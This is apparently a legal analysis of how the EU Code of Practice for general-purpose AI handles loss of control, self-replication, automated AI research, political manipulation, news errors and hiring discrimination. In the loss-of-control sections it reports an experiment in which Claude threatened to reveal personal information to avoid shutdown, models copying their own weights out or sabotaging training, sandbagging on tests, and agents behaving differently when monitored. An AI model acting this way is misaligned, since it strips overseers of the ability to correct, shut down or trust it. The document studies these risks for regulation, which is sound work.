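The Code leaves most accidents to the open search, but it treats another of Recital 110's examples, models that copy themselves or train other models, as part of a named risk. The recital, in the European Commission's online copy, lists these models separately from problems of keeping a model under control, which suggests that the legislators thought such models could be dangerous even while people remained in charge.

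The final Code treats self-replication and models that train other models as possible sources of systemic risk rather than as separate risks. Under Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), loss of control "may emerge from" self-replication, self-improvement or a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", among other causes. Appendix 1.3 lists the abilities to self-replicate and to automate AI research among 14 capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk.

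Every signatory must assess loss of control, so it cannot exclude self-replication by arguing that the risk has no effect on the Union market, as it might with privacy. But loss of control is assessed as a single risk, so a signatory could define all its tiers by a model's ability to evade human oversight, leaving out the model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. If self-replication and AI research were each a named risk, the signatory would have to define tiers for both, forecast when its models would pass them and decide whether each risk was acceptable.

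The Code does not expressly require a self-replication test either. Signatories choose state-of-the-art tests that suit the risk and the model. The provider of a capable coding agent would struggle to justify ignoring self-replication, but it could argue that its other tests cover the same danger.

### When copying or training counts as loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Some cases clearly meet this definition, but others are harder to classify.

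| Case | Loss of control? | Other parts of the Code that apply |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself out of its developer's servers unasked | Yes | Security measures; report within five days |
| An agent starts extra copies because its operator asked for them | No | None in particular |
| A criminal uses a model to spread copies to hacked computers | Probably, once nobody can recall the copies | Cyber offence, if the attack is large and sophisticated |
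| A model trains a successor that people cannot control | Yes | Model Report, on the use of AI in development |
| Models greatly speed up AI research, but people direct them and their successors | Probably not | Open search; Model Report |

The case of the criminal is difficult because the definition of loss of control doesn't specify which "humans" it means, and the criminal may still be able to command the copies when the developer cannot. Under the Code's preamble, signatories interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This supports counting the case as loss of control, at least once the copies have spread so far that no one, including the criminal, can control them.

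The definition of loss of control refers to "a model", not only the model under assessment, so it can cover a new model that the assessed one has built. However, in the Code's glossary, "model" on its own means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, while "AI model" covers models of every kind. If a model trained a small, specialised model that nobody could shut down, the first model would be "creating AI models", but losing control of the small model alone would not literally meet the definition.

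The Code also treats a model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and spies. Signatories must protect against a model that tries to copy its own parameters out of secure storage or sabotages the training of other models. If a model copies itself out, the signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the copy has not yet harmed anyone. These security duties end when the signatory publishes the parameters for download, because anyone can then make a copy.

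### Faster research with people still in charge

Suppose a developer's models design and run most of its experiments, and two years of progress now takes six months. Researchers approve every training run and can stop any model. Nobody has lost control, but the people who test each new generation and the authorities that supervise them have a quarter of the time they used to have.

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in November 2024, would have covered this case because it listed automated AI research as a separate risk. The December draft still mentioned capabilities that could "greatly accelerate" AI research, but included them under loss of human oversight. The final definition of loss of control does not mention acceleration.

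The drafters came closest to giving a reason in a note to the December draft, in the version the European Commission published. They wrote that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but that signatories should consider them when analysing risks. They made this remark about the whole list of risks, not about automated research specifically.

This is sound as a general principle, because an ability has no probability or severity of harm until someone specifies the harm. A model that can run experiments may also find flaws in other models or better treatments for diseases. The principle suits self-replication particularly well. A copy does damage through what it does next or because nobody can stop it, and the named risks already cover much of that. The first draft accordingly listed self-replication only as a dangerous capability, not as a risk.

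It is a weaker reason for dropping automated research. The November entry described both a capability and its consequence, the arrival of unpredictable new models. That consequence was vague, because an unpredictable model is not necessarily harmful. But the drafters could have made the harm more specific, as they did in December when they limited cyber offence to large-scale sophisticated attacks.

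A more specific description was available in a template for developers' safety policies written by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own. The template lists automated AI research as a separate hazard because research could advance "in a way that could outpace safety and alignment measures". This danger can arise while people are still giving the models instructions.

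A signatory can still identify accelerated research as a systemic risk in the open search, and the case for doing so is fairly strong. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models cannot do this research. A developer whose models improved much faster than its competitors' could dominate the markets for software and other services, and Appendix 1.1 gives concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider. The effects would spread along the value chain as other companies built the new models into their products. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development and use, so the risk would not be excluded because it comes from how the signatory chooses to use the model.

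Even a signatory that rejects the risk must describe, in its Model Report to the AI Office, how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Office could use this information to spot a developer that is handing more and more of its research to AI.

But the signatory normally sends the report only when it places the model on the market, and by then it may have used the model for research for months. The Code does require lighter tests throughout development. A developer that never released its research model might try to rely on Article 2(6) of the Act, which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that uses the results to build commercial products would have difficulty making that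 argument.

### What the models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the two as separate risk areas, alongside a third group of tests for skills that come before dangerous abilities. This suggests that self-replication and AI research can be assessed separately, even if they are closely connected.

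The UK's AI Security Institute found that models in controlled environments increasingly show some of the capabilities they would need to copy themselves across the internet, as reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. It also found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when asked to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted. If they did, a low score on a self-replication test would be much weaker evidence that a model could not copy itself.

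The research group Palisade has also tested self-replication, with results ranging from 6% to 81%, according to the title of an article on the website Live in the Future. In every test, Palisade explicitly told the model to break into another computer and make a copy, so the test measured whether models could replicate, not whether they were inclined to. According to the article, real companies protect their systems better than the test's targets were protected, and the machines powerful enough to run a large model are often the best protected.

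These are good reasons not to expect models to start spreading on their own soon. They are less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can give a model the same instruction as a researcher. The results mean that signatories need to test ability and inclination separately. The Code's list of risk sources supports this, since it includes tendencies such as power-seeking as well as capabilities.

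Models can now also complete longer tasks on their own, which matters for AI research. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every eight months, and METR found a similar trend in software development.

At that rate, task length almost triples in a year. The trend may not continue, but under the Code's precautionary principle a signatory should consider both what its models can do today and what they may soon be able to do.

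Models that can complete longer tasks do not necessarily speed up research as a whole, because besides writing code, researchers have to choose what to try, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results. If programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the project still takes 70% as long as before. If progress does accelerate while people still choose what to try, the definition of loss of control probably does not cover that acceleration.

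### What common benchmarks leave out

Developers often report their models' scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well these benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of risk. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

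Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The team gave the same task to three AI models and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the experts' most closely. Its agreement score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It then labelled the whole collection.

Prandi and colleagues found no questions in their collection of benchmark questions on self-replication or self-improvement, evading human oversight, or automated AI research, but more than 100,000 on the tendency to hallucinate. They also grouped the categories under the Code's four named risks, using their own judgement because the Code does not link them. Under this grouping, only 844 questions, about 0.4% of the collection, related to loss of control.

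Even that figure overstates the coverage, because 813 of the 844 questions came from the category for misalignment with human intent, and most of these tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can describe Kant's ethics correctly and still resist being shut down. The other 31 questions covered autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking, and made up less than 0.02% of the collection.

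The choice of benchmarks helps explain the zeros. A question with a written answer can test what a model knows about copying itself, but not whether it can do so. The team also left out coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although coding skill matters for AI research. The check against human experts is weak evidence of how well Gemini would recognise questions on self-replication, since the sample probably contained few or none. The team worked with 13 capabilities, while the final Code has 14, but the missing one concerns fundamental rights and does not affect these results.

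*Bench-2-CoP* is therefore good evidence that a signatory cannot assess loss of control with popular question sets alone, though it does not show that nobody tests for self-replication. The AI Security Institute's tests, which give models tasks to carry out, cover two of the three capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. The Code allows question sets as one method among several, but also requires open-ended testing and enough effort to bring out what a model can do.

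### Testing agents instead of models

To copy itself to another computer, a model needs software that lets it run commands and reach a network, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. The danger therefore depends partly on the agent built around the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the AI Act and the Code deal with such agents.

They find that several of the Code's sources of risk match problems that agents raise, including learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems. They also note that signatories must test how a model behaves when it has tools and pursues a goal over many steps, not just how it answers single requests. In this respect, the Code is better suited to agents than the benchmarks are.

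Gardhouse and colleagues give an example of why such tests matter for loss of control. In an experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The model did not need to copy itself to resist shutdown, so a self-replication test alone would have missed this behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents can behave differently when they expect to be monitored.

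Their main criticism is that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. A model's provider cannot foresee every combination of tools and permissions that customers will use. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to update their Model Reports if new tools or uses materially undermine their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. But signatories first have to find out what their customers have built. They should therefore repeat their self-replication tests when customers start to give agents much wider access, even if the model has not changed.

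## Disinformation and threats to democracy

Harmful manipulation, the fourth risk named in the Code, overlaps with three phrases in Recital 110 about democracy and false information, but it covers only organised attempts to change what people believe or do. Other threats to public debate, such as chatbots that accidentally misreport the news, fall under the Code's open search for further risks, where a signatory may decide that they are not systemic.

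### Comparing the wording

The table sets phrases from the recital, in the European Commission's online copy, beside the definition by Samwald and colleagues in Appendix 1.4.

| Recital 110 | Harmful manipulation in the Code | What the Code's wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "facilitation of disinformation" | "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Small-scale campaigns, since the target must be a large population or powerful decision-makers |
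| "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" | "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" | False statements that nobody intended |
| "negative effects on democratic processes" | Capabilities that "could undermine democratic processes" | Damage to elections or public debate without a manipulator |

Disinformation usually means falsehoods spread on purpose, while misinformation can be an honest mistake. Because the Code of Practice uses the word "strategic", its mandatory list covers disinformation but not misinformation.

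The Code covers more than the recital's "disinformation" in one respect, because manipulation does not have to involve a false statement. A campaign that used true but misleading stories to frighten people away from polling stations could count as manipulation.

The first draft's broader entry on manipulation, which referred to trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge, also covered harm that can occur without anyone manipulating people. The entry included large-scale misinformation, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and election interference and the "homogenisation" of knowledge, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Homogenisation means that people who ask the same few models end up with the same facts and arguments, even if every answer is accurate.

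The December draft, in the version the European Commission published, kept election interference and added "coordinated and sophisticated manipulation campaigns". The drafters removed misinformation, loss of trust in the media and homogenisation of knowledge from the entry, and gave no reason in their note on the changes.

The final Code gives false content as an example for the open search for risks, but it does not name trust in the media or sameness of knowledge. A signatory would have to identify them itself, perhaps as risks to society as a whole.

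The part that stayed on the mandatory list also drew criticism. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) called the language on democratic processes abstract and wanted the Code to name concrete threats to elections, such as deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The definition already covers such calls if they target a large population, but signatories have to work out the scenarios themselves. They discussed how to do this at the third meeting of their taskforce, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

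### How far chatbots shift political views

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

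The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on participants remained.

The team then looked at what makes a model persuasive:

- **Size.** Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points.
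- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Instructions.** Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
- **Personalisation.** Giving a model information about the participant added 0.4 points on average.

The Code lists personalised targeting as one of three methods of manipulation, alongside persuasion and deception, but the experiments found that personalisation had only a small effect. The Code still covers manipulation without personalised targeting, because persuasion or deception is enough on its own. However, a signatory that tested mainly for personalisation would be testing the weakest method. The experiments also covered only the tailoring of arguments. A campaign can use personal data to choose whom to contact, which may matter more.

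Llama 3.1 8B, a small model trained with less than a tenth of the computation at the Act's threshold, was persuasive too, moving opinions by about 6 points. The effect rose to about 9 points, level with an older GPT-4o, when the team used a version of GPT-4o to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The higher figure therefore relied on help from a large model, but a provider could still use these results to argue that manipulation is not specific to the most advanced models. Signatories cannot use that argument to avoid assessing the risk, because the Code names it.

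In 2025 it was still unclear whether models could be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

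| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

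The advantage seems to come from the amount of information a model can produce. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A provider could in principle reduce the risk with the same limits, but few customers would want a chatbot with such slow, short replies.

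These experiments are strong evidence that models can persuade people, but weaker evidence that they harm democracy. Participants had agreed to hold a conversation, whereas a voter can close the chat window or hear the other side later. Neither study measured votes. Changing someone's mind with accurate evidence is also not obviously a "distortion" of their beliefs. The best evidence of distortion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who checked 466,769 claims by the models and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

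Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The covert operations fit the Code's definition well, since it focuses on conversations over several turns and influence that people cannot detect.

### Errors in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study unintentionally false answers from AI assistants. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

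In the EBU–BBC study of AI assistants, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of the answers, and 20% contained major factual errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing (MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*). The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope months after his death, and that Gemini misreported changes to a law on disposable vapes.

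The 45% figure includes answers with missing context or bad links, so the 20% figure is closer to a rate of false answers. The judges applied set criteria, but they worked for news organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience. According to a companion toolkit from the EBU, the evaluation took place in June and July 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, called the failings "systemic" and warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". By "systemic" he meant that the errors recur across countries and languages, but Article 3(65) uses a different test. His warning is plausible, though the study did not measure how the answers affected readers. The audience was also still fairly small. MediaPost cites a 2025 survey in which 7% of people who follow news online, and 15% of those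 under 25, got news from AI assistants.

The Code's mandatory list reaches most of what the persuasion experiments tested and almost nothing of what the broadcasters found.

| Case | Harmful manipulation? |
|---|---|
| A party uses a model to feed false claims to a million voters | Yes |
| A foreign agency uses a model to deceive a minister before a decision | Yes |
| A provider secretly trains its chatbot to favour one party | Probably, since the provider is pursuing an aim |
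| A chatbot gives many voters the wrong election date by mistake | No |
| Readers lose trust in newspapers because chatbots misquote them | No |
| Millions of people receive the same short summary of a political dispute | No |

The secretly trained chatbot resembles the danger the Act's negotiators described in their March 2025 letter, that influential models might adopt more extreme political positions. If a model drifted that way without anyone intending it, the case would come under the open search for other systemic risks.

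### Are unintended falsehoods specific to advanced models?

A signatory can argue, as with hallucinations in general, that unintended falsehood is not a systemic risk because the most advanced models make fewer such errors than older ones. Errors persist, however, even in specialised products. Hacker and colleagues cite error rates of 17% and 33% for two companies' legal research tools.

The usual reply to this objection is that better models reach more people, so they may well do more total harm even with a lower error rate. For example, a new model that gets 10% of ten million election questions wrong produces a million false answers, while an old model that gets 20% of one million wrong produces 200,000. But a weak model can be popular too, so this reply alone does not answer the objection.

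A better reply is that people trust a more capable model more and check it less. Suppose the old model gets 20% of answers wrong, the new model gets 10% wrong, and users catch every error in the answers they check. If users check 80% of the old model's answers, it misleads them in 4% of cases. If they check only 30% of the new model's answers, it misleads them in 7% of cases. The risk per question is then higher *because* the model is better, and the signatory can no longer reject that risk by pointing to a lower error rate.

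These figures are invented, and the real ones may show the opposite. The idea has some indirect support. The EBU's toolkit lists an over-confident tone among the assistants' faults, and the persuasion experiments found that messages dense with factual claims change minds most, though those models were instructed to persuade. A signatory could settle the question for its own model by showing people false answers from an old and a new version and counting how many they believe. Without such a test, it has little basis for rejecting the risk if millions of people use its model to follow elections.

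The risk that people's knowledge becomes too similar is less clearly systemic, because it arises when many people use the same few models, no matter how good those models are.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids the argument about capabilities. It applies its rules on systemic risk to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34(1) lists four categories of risk that their providers must assess:

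- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

Palumbo (2026) explains in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that these providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year, reduce the risks and undergo an outside audit. Under the DSA, a service's reach makes its risks systemic, whereas under the AI Act a model with few users can also pose systemic risks.

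The harm does not have to be intentional, and the provider does not have to compare its service with older ones. False statements about candidates or voting procedures therefore fall under the third category, as Hacker and colleagues note, but only if a designated platform or search engine has built generative AI into its service.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to elections.

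It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT this covers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission described it as a "hybrid service" because it does more than search the web. About 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but they are only some of its users. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the names of the candidates in a local election. The answer should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

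Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the chat function could be included because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and chat may be one. This reading is sensible, since a user can move from search to conversation within one exchange without noticing. The Commission could also have called ChatGPT a platform, but Stan points out that platforms are protected from liability for content their users upload, so the label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are somebody else's content.

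The designation will also give outside researchers the right to request data from OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Such research could supply the evidence on media pluralism that the broadcasters' study lacks, and signatories could use it in their open search.

The DSA does not fill this gap for models that people use outside a designated service. Suppose ten companies build news apps on the same model and each app has 10 million users in the EU. Each app is well below the 45 million threshold, so none has to assess its effect on elections under Article 34, although a flaw in the model could mislead up to 100 million people. A campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is not a platform either. If it posts the results on a large social network, the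 network must assess how such content spreads but does not control the model.

The AI Act therefore has to cover these uses, but Recital 118 could weaken its effect. Under the recital, a provider that embeds its model in a designated platform or search engine and manages the risks under the DSA is presumed to have met its corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this approach can work only if the DSA assessment considers how the model and the platform increase each other's risks. The presumption should also apply only within the designated service. OpenAI could rely on its DSA assessment for false answers in ChatGPT's search results, but not for the same errors in a news app that another company has built on OpenAI's model.

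## Discrimination

Harmful manipulation covers much deliberate disinformation, but none of the Code's four named risks covers discrimination as such. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination, and the drafters kept large-scale discrimination on the Code's mandatory list until March 2025.

The final Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, refers to discrimination in three places.

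| Place in the Code | Wording | What it means for a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.1, examples for the open search | "non-discrimination" | It must draw upon this example when it lists risks that could be systemic |
| Appendix 1.3, sources of risk | "discriminatory bias" | It must treat this as a tendency that could give rise to a systemic risk |
| Appendix 1.4, harmful manipulation | "exploitation based on protected characteristics" | It must assess this, but only as a possible result of manipulation |

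Protected characteristics are traits such as sex, ethnic origin and age, on which equality law restricts unequal treatment. The reference to them in the manipulation definition would cover a mass campaign that used a model to frighten older people into handing over their savings. Unfair rejections of job applicants involve no manipulation, so a signatory has to assess them in full only if it decides that they meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

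Hiring is a useful test of that definition because several research teams have recently measured how models choose between applicants. Suppose several suppliers build a leading developer's model into their recruitment software, and thousands of European employers use that software to decide whom to interview. The developer must decide whether the unfair rejection of applicants because of their race, sex or age is a systemic risk.

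### Does bias grow with capability?

The most likely reading is that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in older ones.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs and answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

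OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names. OpenAI's models favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026.

A preference for Black applicants is also discrimination, so the size of the gap matters more here than its direction. The gap did not grow with capability. The largest, 3.01 points, was in the small Llama 3.1 8B, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, most later models favoured women, and one of OpenAI's 2026 models showed no clear preference.

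The trend depends on a single model from 2023, and many of the newer models were small, cheap versions of their developers' best ones. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again using names to signal race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

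Models may behave well because they recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time and usually described the exercise as a test of bias. So the researchers also hid the names among applications of different quality. Only 2% of the models' descriptions then mentioned a bias test, and the hiring rankings still showed no detectable penalty for minority applicants.

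The developer therefore has a strong argument that the risk of discrimination by race or sex is not specific to advanced models, but neither team tested for discrimination by age.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten openly available models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers varied the race, sex and age of one candidate. They covered 76 occupations and ran 121,600 trials per model.

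Models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants after post-training than before, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction. They also became better at picking candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job. For one model, Olmo, the researchers could trace both changes to the same training step, in which the model learns from example answers.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that bias can rise with capability. But all ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, and older chatbots also went through post-training, so the result does not show that the most advanced models are more biased against older people than last year's were.

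The better argument for specificity is that advanced models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them. The pattern also held for 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

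This matters because a rejected applicant can normally try other employers. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected model, around 20% got none.

Much of that 20% may not be discrimination, since good judges will agree about a weak applicant. Bone and colleagues' figures better separate discrimination from justified agreement. Post-training raised the share of applicants who were rejected everywhere from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among post-trained models, the share ranged from 12.2% in the least affected demographic group to 21.7% in the most affected, mainly because of age. The researchers gave every group the same qualifications, so merit cannot explain the difference.

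Hacker and colleagues add that implicit bias, which shows up in indirect tests of a model's associations, seems to increase with model size in the Llama and GPT families, though the overall findings are mixed. The developer in the example could fairly conclude from its test that its model is no worse than earlier models at comparing a Black and a White applicant, but not that it adds nothing to the risk of an older applicant being turned down everywhere.

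### Is the impact significant?

A small bias can affect many people. Suppose tools built on the model screen 50 million applications a year in the EU, 10 million of them from people over 45. If the model lowers an older applicant's chance of an interview by one percentage point, older people lose 100,000 interviews a year. Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring also distorts the economy, because it keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best. That distortion would count as an effect on the "Union market" even if the term is read in a strictly economic sense.

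The developer could reply that its model is fairer than the people it replaces. If human recruiters favour White applicants by 1.6 points and the model by 0.2, employers who switch to the model discriminate less. This is a serious argument for using the model, but it does not fully answer the legal question, because Article 3(65) refers to a model's negative effects and does not provide for offsetting them against human failings. Human bias also varies a great deal between employers, as Bone and colleagues point out, so an applicant whom one recruiter treats unfairly may do better with the next.

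A second reply is that employers still fill the same jobs. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that uniform screening can even benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those with several offers can choose between them. On this view, the harm lies in who gets the jobs, not how many there are, and its effect on the economy might be slight. The harm would still count as an effect on the market if fundamental rights are part of the market, as Hacker and colleagues believe.

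The three studies of hiring bias used names or job data from the United States. None tested how a model treats a Turkish name on a German application or a Roma name on a Czech one, and this gap matters more than either reply. A European provider that relied on the studies' reassuring results would be assuming that bias works the same way in other languages and against other minorities.

### Does it spread along the value chain?

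This is the easiest condition to meet. The recruitment software takes on the model's preferences and applies them for every employer that uses it. Leading models tend to share errors, so choosing a supplier that uses a different model may not help an employer avoid a bias.

However, the software company writes the instructions, chooses what the model sees and may leave the final decision to a person. Vohra and Ravikiran found that appearing first in a list improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or sex. The company could shuffle the order and remove names. Age is harder to hide, because a long career reveals it even without a date of birth.

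These choices show that a supplier can stop a bias from spreading, but not that every supplier will, and Article 3(65) requires only that the risk *can* spread. The developer's best grounds for rejecting the risk therefore fall under the first condition, and they are much stronger for race and sex than for age. If its model is common in recruitment, the developer should treat hiring discrimination as a systemic risk unless its own European tests, including tests on age, give it a good reason not to.

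### Do other laws already deal with it?

The drafters shortened the list partly because they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they removed. This argument is stronger for hiring than for most uses of AI, because at least three sets of rules apply to hiring.

| Rules | Who has the main duty | What they require in hiring | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Supplier of the hiring tool, with some duties for the employer | Examine data for bias, correct it and allow human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
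| Equality law | Employer | No unjustified disadvantage because of a protected characteristic | Now |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Usually the employer | Fair use of applicants' data; limits on fully automated decisions | Now |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate the risk, if it is systemic | Since 2 August 2025 |

The high-risk rules come closest to replacing an assessment by the model's developer. Annex III of the Act classifies software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The company that sells such a tool knows the job, the applicants and the instructions it gives the model. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the way a test is set up can matter as much as the applicant's background, which supports leaving the testing to that company. A developer's general test before release may be a poor predictor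 of how a particular product will behave.

But employers and applicants will have to wait for these rules. When the drafters removed discrimination in March 2025, the rules for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, one year after the start of the developers' duties. The National Law Review confirms that the postponement to December 2027 covers employment tools, so the gap is now 28 months.

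The delay also exempts some systems after it ends. Under Article 111(2), as worded in the EU's amending regulation, the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new customers without following those rules. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but tools for private employers have no such deadline. The exemption may not last long for tools built on general-purpose models, because replacing the underlying model would often be a significant design change.

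Equality law applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It also prohibits neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, so an employer can break it without meaning to. But somebody has to notice the discrimination before the law can be enforced. An applicant sees one rejection and an employer sees only its own applicants, so neither can tell that hundreds of other employers are rejecting the same group.

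In June 2026, Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The case arose under American law and concerns harm that applicants say has already happened, whereas Article 55 is meant to make developers look for such harm beforehand.

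### When the bias comes with the model

A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may have a duty to remove bias that it did not cause. It can compare results for different groups, change the model's instructions or withhold graduation dates from the model, but it usually cannot examine the data and training steps that produced the bias. Bone and colleagues could trace Olmo's age bias to one training step only because its developer had published intermediate versions of the model, which customers of a closed model do not have.

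Some of the Act's rules help such a company. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limits. Under Article 25(4), the supplier of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's supplier needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule but also postponed the part of the Act that contains it, so a hiring company cannot rely on Article 25 until December 2027.

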